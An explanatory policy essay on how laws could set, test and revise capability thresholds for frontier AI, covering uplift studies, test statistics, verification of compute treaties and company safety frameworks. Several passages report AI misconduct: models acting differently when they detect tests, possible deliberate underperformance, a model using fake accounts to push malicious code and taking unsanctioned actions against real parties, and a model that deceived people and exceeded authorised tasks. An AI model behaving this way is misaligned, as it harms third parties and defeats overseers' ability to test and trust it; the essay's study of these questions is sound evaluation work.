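Suppose a law forbids anyone to release a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. To apply the law to the flaw-finding model, an agency would have to do five things:

1. Name the harmful task. "Break into" could mean reading one employee's email or taking control of every machine, and a model might manage only the first.
2. Choose a test that stands in for the task. The agency can't let the model attack a real company, so it builds a practice network.
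3. Bring out the model's best performance, which testers call *elicitation*. They switch off the model's refusals, supply hacking tools and allow plenty of time.
4. Compare the result with a baseline. If a student with free software can break into the same network in an afternoon, the model adds little danger.
5. Set a margin of safety. If 30 successful break-ins out of 40 would be dangerous, the agency might act at 20, in case its testers have missed some of the model's ability.

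Raman and colleagues recommend a safety margin because capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data. They also recommend testing capabilities and models in combination. A model that writes convincing emails and another that finds software flaws might be more capable together than either is alone.

For the baseline, Raman and colleagues would separate "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk, but they stop short of drawing red lines themselves.

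### Measuring uplift

The baseline matters especially for weapons, because much of the relevant science is already in libraries. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to make "uplift" measurable in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, defined in advance who counted as a non-expert, what kind of attack the study covered and what counted as an improvement.

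For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants had to have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. They wrote plans for imaginary attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group had only the internet and a conventional search engine, another had the AI model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise the plan on a second day. Experts graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group had written them.

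This design separates two kinds of help. Comparing people who had the model from the start with people who didn't shows whether the model helps someone write a plan from scratch. Comparing the third group's two versions shows whether it improves an existing plan. The second comparison is weaker because nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from having another day to think.

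Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift, meaning a material addition to what people can already do, only for radiological weapons. The wording of a limit could therefore decide whether the model breaches it. A ban on models that give "expert-level instructions" might apply in several fields, while a ban on models that provide material uplift would apply only to radiological weapons.

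The experts graded plans, so the results don't show whether anyone could have carried out those plans. The study also excluded trained scientists, and a model might help them more or less than it helps beginners.

Uplift studies need many participants. Suppose 20 people work without a model and two succeed, while 20 others use the model and four succeed. The success rate has doubled, but even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in three. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation trial that compared 15 teams planning biological attacks, some using models from 2023 and some not, and found no statistically significant difference. A trial that small could easily have missed a real effect.

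The baseline can also move as new models are released. If each model raises a novice's chance of success by a fifth over the last one, each increase may look too small to cause alarm, but after five releases the chance would be about two and a half times what it was (1.2<sup>5</sup>). An agency can detect the cumulative increase by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI, as well as with the tools the public has now.

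### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

If a model breaks into the practice network, the agency knows that it can. If the model fails, it may have been unlucky. When every attempt fails, the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence after *n* independent attempts solves

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

For 30 attempts, *p* is 9.5 per cent. A model with that success rate would fail all 30 attempts about one time in twenty. The approximation 3/n gives 10 per cent.

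An attacker may also make far more attempts than the agency does. A model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of failing all 30 of the agency's attempts (0.97<sup>30</sup>). An attacker who ran it 100 times would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>).

Suppose the law sets the limit at a 5 per cent success rate per attempt, and the agency requires 95 per cent confidence before ruling either way.

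| Test result | What the agency can conclude | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 30 | The rate is below 9.5 per cent | Unclear |
| 0 successes in 59 | The rate is just below 5 per cent | Within the limit |
| 3 successes in 10 | The rate is above 8.7 per cent | Breach |
| 12 successes in 12 | The rate is above 78 per cent | Breach |

Three successes in ten attempts are enough to prove a breach, but a system can fail thirty times in a row and still have the prohibited capability. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. It was the first model to complete the attack. A model with a 30 per cent success rate has about a one in three chance of failing three attempts in a row, so AISI could have missed this capability if it had stopped after three.

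These calculations apply only to the network that the agency built. Even a thousand failures there would be little evidence that the system would fail on a differently designed network, so running more attempts can't make up for a poorly chosen test.

### Models that can do better than their scores

A model may also fail because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools. AISI gave some models up to 100 million tokens per attempt and plotted the steps completed against the tokens used. The graph shows whether a model was still making progress when it reached its token limit, in which case its score is a lower bound on its ability.

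An agency should specify how testers must try to draw out a system's capabilities as carefully as it specifies the test itself. A law could require testers to use at least as much computing power, time and specialised software as a well-funded attacker would have. That standard would rise as attackers' resources grow.

Some models also notice when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a significant choice. They found strong signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results.

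A model can undermine a capability test by deliberately doing badly, or a behaviour test by behaving well only while it thinks somebody is watching. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during an AISI hacking test to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

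Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 per cent. A newer model that recognised the test could behave well in all 43 runs and still take such actions just as often in ordinary use.

The institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet, as it normally did at the time, but has since stopped doing so. Cutting the connection protects outsiders but makes a test less realistic and probably easier for a model to recognise.

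### The UK institute's hardest network test

AISI spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted way in, so a model would have to find a route the designers didn't know about.

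On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
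|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra has only eleven results because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

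The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This was the right choice for measuring a capability, because thieves who stole the weights could remove the safeguards too, but it makes the result a poor guide to what customers can do with the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's staff might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. Because of the head start, the test didn't fully measure whether the models could have got in from outside.

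Even so, the result is strong evidence that both models can do most of what the imaginary law forbids. Twelve successes in twelve runs can't be luck, and the older model's failures show that the network wasn't trivial.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to other targets. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "elite". An agency's result would therefore have depended on its choice of test, ranging from a perfect score on Zero Energy to zero on Irregular's elite challenges.

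The wording of the limit can help decide between such tests. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is a reasonable stand-in for the second ability but a poor one for the first, because it is a single simulated network. Since either ability is enough, AISI could conclude that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

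Low costs also make it easier to test whether a system lacks a capability. At $168 a run, the 299 failures needed to rule out a success rate of 1 per cent would cost about $50,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Uplift studies are much harder to enlarge, because each extra result requires another participant and more hours of expert grading.

### Judging whether a model's aims are safe

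Testers can agree on whether a model broke into a network. *Misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is much harder to test for because the model might hide those aims.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely. The company reasoned that its models probably couldn't do much serious harm undetected, that the misalignment it knew about would cause little harm, and that severe misalignment it had missed was very unlikely. It based the last claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training and an assessment of the finished models. It acknowledged that the models might be better at hiding things, or at recognising tests, than it believed.

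In October, the evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

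If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, there will be less reason to think each more capable model is safe. The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A favourable result is weaker evidence of safety if the methods often miss dangerous models. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that an assessment clears 95 per cent of safe models. If it also clears 80 per cent of dangerous ones, a favourable result lowers the chance of danger only to 8.6 per cent. If it clears just 5 per cent of dangerous ones, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. An agency should therefore ask how often an assessment has caught models that researchers had deliberately made dangerous.

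The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### When a developer hides a breach

All these tests require somebody to hand over the model. A developer that has secretly trained a prohibited model won't do that, and a government that has broken a treaty may help conceal the model. Most of the absolute bans that Schwab and colleagues counted don't specify how anyone would detect a violation.

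*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines what inspectors could check, for both declared and undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that the developer trained the models it reported, in the way it reported, and that those models have the required properties. They must also confirm that nobody is doing undeclared work, in known or hidden data centres. The study, based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent sources of evidence.

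| Source of evidence | What it could reveal | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Technical problems remain, and a country may not trust the chip's maker |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers to check the declarations |
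| Staff who report wrongdoing | False records or secret projects | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence agencies | Any of these | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first three would let inspectors account for a data centre's computing time. The data centre lists its jobs, inspectors rerun a sample to check the list, and the developer then shows that too little time is left over for a prohibited training run.

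A strict limit on computation needs much better inspection than a loose one. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. Under the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would have to account for about 97 per cent of that work, because the other 3 per cent would be enough for a violation. The centre could not reach a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> in 90 days, even if it hid all its work. A strict limit demands even more of inspectors if a developer can combine unexplained computing time from several sites.

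Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can work out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think countries could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removed any. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer could spread one training run across many small sites. New chips could also report their own locations, but those reports would be trustworthy only if nobody could extract the secret key used to authenticate them.

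To enforce a rule on capabilities, inspectors would also have to know that the model they tested was the one the developer used. Secure hardware could run an agreed test on a model without revealing the weights to the inspectors or the test questions to the developer. Software could also confirm that the developer then deployed the same file. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. They also warn that flaws in the science behind a test would limit its value, even if the test were perfectly secure.

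The two studies differ most on whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart think these are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues agree that countries could set them up quickly but call their effectiveness unclear. The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people work on the hidden project. If each person has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 staff has an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year, and a project with ten has an 18 per cent chance. A government that picked loyal staff and threatened their families could make both figures much lower. As AI does more of the research, a secret project may also need fewer people.

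Both teams are cautiously optimistic about the long run. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that developers could get around the technical measures until engineers have built them and tested them by attacking them. Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many agreements even at short notice if they opened their data centres to inspectors. Most of the methods they describe still need years of research.

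The methods in Baker and colleagues' study cover work that uses thousands of chips for months. They wouldn't cover many of the sites that MIRI's draft treaty would monitor, some of which have little more than 16 H100s. They also wouldn't cover a gang running one stolen copy of the flaw-finding model. Verification can also cause harm if inspectors leak commercial secrets or one government gains control over everyone's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

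Breaches can stay hidden by accident, even when a developer has all the records and is looking for them. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had got into real computer systems during hacking tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered a fourth case only while gathering records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

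### Who should run the tests

Developers know their models best and can usually elicit the most from them, but they lose money if a model fails a test. Outside evaluators have less to lose, but they depend on developers for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot, begun in February 2026, that assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily.

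In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

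*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

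These are good reasons not to rely on METR alone, but METR's October review shows that a dependent evaluator can still publish unwelcome findings. The criticism about authority is harder to answer, and only a law could fix the problem. A government tester such as AISI has no product to sell, and a legislature could give it the power to demand a model and publish a verdict. The tester would still need the developer's engineers to help with elicitation, so the law should punish developers for withholding tools or knowledge that would have raised the model's score.

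Better auditors wouldn't solve everything. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants have agreed on what counts as revenue, but Ajeya Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra also warns that companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify, and for both reasons worries that talk of "auditing" has got ahead of the science.

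### When the result is unclear

More access doesn't always produce a clearer answer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't easily judge for themselves.

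METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If a law applied once a model had crossed a threshold, a finding like this would leave an agency unsure whether the law applied.

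When early tests of Astra could not rule out the "Critical" level, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and security as if the model had reached it. Legislators could likewise put the burden of proof on developers, but they would have to specify how much testing is enough. Otherwise the law would work as a ban, as New Zealand's did for recreational drugs. For the 5 per cent limit, for example, the law could require 59 failed attempts in a row, on several networks, with an agreed budget for each.

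The default for unclear results also affects how thoroughly developers test. If a company may release its model after an unclear result, it benefits from small, weak tests, because these seldom prove anything. If it must wait instead, it has a reason to pay for more attempts and better test networks. It would still have no reason to elicit the model's best performance, so someone else should run the final test.

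## Revising the line when technology passes it

A test shows which side of a line a model is on today. Models keep improving, so someone also has to be able to move the line, preferably before it stops reflecting the actual danger.

### Who can move each line

The bodies that maintain these lines work at very different speeds.

| Line | Who can change it | Procedure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
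| Chemical weapons schedules | The treaty's members | The Executive Council recommends a change, and all members decide if anyone objects within 90 days | About 19 months for the Novichoks |
| US drug schedules | The DEA, or Congress | A scientific evaluation and public rulemaking, or a temporary emergency order | More than 30 months for cannabis, still unfinished; as little as 30 days for an emergency order |
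| US Select Agent list | The CDC and APHIS | A review every two years, then public comment | More than four years for the last large revision |
| EU prohibited practices | Parliament and the Council | A new law, which the Commission must propose | About six months for nudification apps |
| Company frameworks | The company | An internal decision | Four versions of Anthropic's policy in 91 days |

These times start at different points. The cannabis figure, for example, runs from the formal proposal, while the EU figure runs from the first calls for a ban. But the gap between the treaty's time and the company's is too wide for that to explain. Anthropic's version history lists new texts on 24 February, 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026, and the company needed nobody else's consent to issue them.

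A company's freedom to revise its own line also makes that line the easiest to weaken. Russia could delay the Novichok amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention by objecting to it, but no country can quietly take sarin off the convention's Schedule 1.

### Nineteen months of AI progress

METR measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If an AI threshold took as long to change as the chemical schedules did, time horizons would meanwhile grow by a factor of

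2<sup>19/3.6</sup> ≈ 39.

Models that could do an hour's work when negotiations began would be able to do a full working week's by the time the negotiations ended. A government that wanted a new limit in force before models reached that level would therefore have to propose it while they could manage only an hour's work. Time horizons grew by roughly this much between March 2025 and November 2026, when the longest of any public model rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours, although METR used harder tasks for the later figure.

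The factor of 39 is sensitive to the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days over the whole record, which give rises of about 21-fold and eightfold over 19 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that changing any of the assumptions it tested moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error in the November estimate would put the rise between 28-fold and 58-fold.

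A legal threshold depends on individual models' time horizons, which are much less certain than the trend. In the same reanalysis, counting human testers' failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Whether a law with a ten-hour threshold covered a model could therefore depend on how the agency treated those failures. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a more extreme case. METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test.

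A fortyfold rise in task length also doesn't make a model forty times as capable, let alone forty times as dangerous. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, where current models are, equal multiples of task length came closer to equal steps in difficulty, so this objection applies mainly to the early part of METR's chart.

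Progress has also been faster on tasks that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures are good evidence that real work is messier than a benchmark, but they give legislators little reassurance about hacking, because an attacker can check at once whether an attempt has worked, just as on a benchmark.

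The Chemical Weapons Convention could tolerate this delay because nerve agents don't become more lethal in the meantime, and the treaty's general ban covered the Novichoks throughout. An AI law that copied the schedules and the slow procedure for updating them, but left out the general ban, would not prohibit a dangerous new capability during a similar 19-month delay.

### Attaching safeguards to capability levels

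AI companies have decided in advance what they will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company had to move from the second level to the third. The third level required stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic activated the third level in May 2025. It left the fourth and fifth largely undefined, intending to write them when it knew more about the models that would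 need them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, has two levels, "High" and "Critical", for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and ties them to security measures and limits on deployment. It also sets lower alert thresholds to give the company time to prepare. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for hacking but had not reached the critical capability level.

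Thresholds with similar names can be set at very different levels. Anthropic's current line for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is whether AI can produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic would have crossed its line, but OpenAI would be well short of that test.

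*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have scored 54 per cent, so the youth of the field can't fully explain the low scores. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its word. The scores measure only what companies have written down, and some may do more in practice.

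### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The strictest safeguards, including protection against theft by governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with these recommendations and covers competitors in an appendix.

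Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials ended, there were more powerful models. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, one company could not meet the highest standards alone. The RAND Corporation had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Speaking to *TIME*, one executive questioned whether unilateral promises made sense when competitors are "blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

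According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also justified the change by arguing that the old policy gave it a reason not to notice that it had crossed a line, since admitting it could mean very costly safeguards or a pause.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that some also concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. Since its second version, the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to pass the same threshold. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, but worried that other companies would now weaken their own promises without publishing as much in return.

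On both readings, the promise was weaker than it looked, because the escape clause applied when rivals were racing ahead, which is when a pledge to stop is most useful. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports that also cover some models it uses only internally. The reports help outsiders see what the company is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research twice in about six months. Before February, the next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3.0 replaced this with a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The table of contents of Anthropic's August risk report lists a further update to the threshold.

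### What companies did when models reached the line

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

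This is *staged release*, in which a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access as it learns more. It works well for hacking capabilities, because defenders can use the head start to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. It is less useful for biological weapons, since nobody can remove people's vulnerability to disease in two months. Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model was better at exploiting flaws, by about seven months of normal progress, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

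OpenAI faced a harder decision with GPT-6 Astra, which it treated as having reached the Critical level for hacking. The UK institute's network test later supported that rating. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. The framework never promised to withhold a Critical model permanently, but many readers would have taken "Critical" to mean that the company would stop, not that it would release the model with stronger safeguards.

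On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the UK institute's network faster and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra had. The company had held back one model for its behaviour, then released another that was stronger in the capability it rated Critical. That may be reasonable, because a deceptive model is dangerous even when its users are honest, but it does little about the risk of thieves stealing the weights.

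### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the disclosure in an amendment to the company's stock market prospectus but found no separate announcement. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

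The two statements are compatible, because the policy applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of progress. Including forecasts is sensible because tests show that research has sped up only after it has happened, and Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had missed such an acceleration before. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. When METR reviewed the company's private August figures, it calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the line in July. No available measurement is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the decision depends on judgment.

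Crossing the threshold committed Anthropic to pursue goals such as keeping central records of its AI development and searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, but did not require it to slow down.

Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On 30 November, its chief executive announced that it had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and was not responding to a security incident, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping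 AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

The announcement followed heavy criticism. Earlier that month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7 per cent after news of the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors will always punish a company for caution.

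The delay shows that a company can pause without promising to. A promise would add a condition that other people can look up. Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, but nobody outside the company can tell what would satisfy it or what would make it pause again.

### A line drawn too early

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 is the usual example of a premature line. The company published the smallest version of the model in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Two graduate students had already released their own copy of the full model in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Holding the model back therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by six months at most.

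The mistake was easy to correct because OpenAI only had to publish a blog post, whereas a legislature would have had to repeal a statute. Unlike a ban on building the model, staged release also produced evidence, because outside researchers could study the smaller versions for signs of misuse before the larger ones came out.

Anthropic was similarly cautious in 2025 when it activated its third safety level without being sure that its new model had passed the threshold. Customers could still use the model, and most never encountered the new filters. If the caution was unnecessary, it wasted some computing power and wrongly blocked a few questions from biologists. When the evidence is as limited as it was in 2019, early conditions are usually better than an early ban, unless delaying a ban could be catastrophic.

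A false alarm also makes the next warning less credible. People who remembered GPT-2 had some reason to doubt Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview seven years later, but they would have been wrong on the main point.

### Designing a line that can move

The simplest response to changing technology is to replace a fixed threshold with a relative one. A law could cover the ten most capable models at any time instead of setting a number of operations. This rule would never go out of date, but it would select models by rank rather than by danger. Once ten better models existed, the law would no longer cover the flaw-finding model, though that model could still break into the same hospital. The law would also cover the top ten models even if all of them were harmless.

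Some companies instead measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across companies. Each release could then add a little risk without breaking any company's rule. Testers can miss a rise in uplift in the same way when their baseline moves. A fixed threshold makes this drift visible, and it works better when the danger doesn't change, as with help making a known nerve agent. A relative threshold is more useful for deciding which models an agency should examine first.

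An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule. If they had banned GPT-2, an expiry date would have ended the ban, because nobody would have renewed it. But a rule can also expire because the legislature is deadlocked. The US ban on certain semi-automatic rifles lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, and its opponents only had to prevent a vote. Congress could avoid this by putting the expiry date on a number in the rule, such as a compute threshold, rather than on the ban itself. If nobody renewed the threshold, an agency would set the next one.

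Emergency listing lets an agency act first and collect the evidence later, as the DEA does with its temporary orders on drugs. For AI, an agency might restrict a newly discovered capability for a year while it ran proper tests. The restriction would do nothing about weights that developers had already published, and even a 30-day notice period would give them time to publish others before it took effect. Officials working in a hurry will also list some harmless things, as the DEA did with two inactive relatives of fentanyl, so the order should expire unless the tests support it.

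Regular review fails when the interval is too long or the reviewers have no power. At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons would grow tenfold between annual reviews and a hundredfold between reviews held every two years. The European Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year, but it can only report its findings. It might be better to trigger a review when something specific happens, such as a model doubling the best score on an agreed test, though developers would then have a reason to avoid the test.

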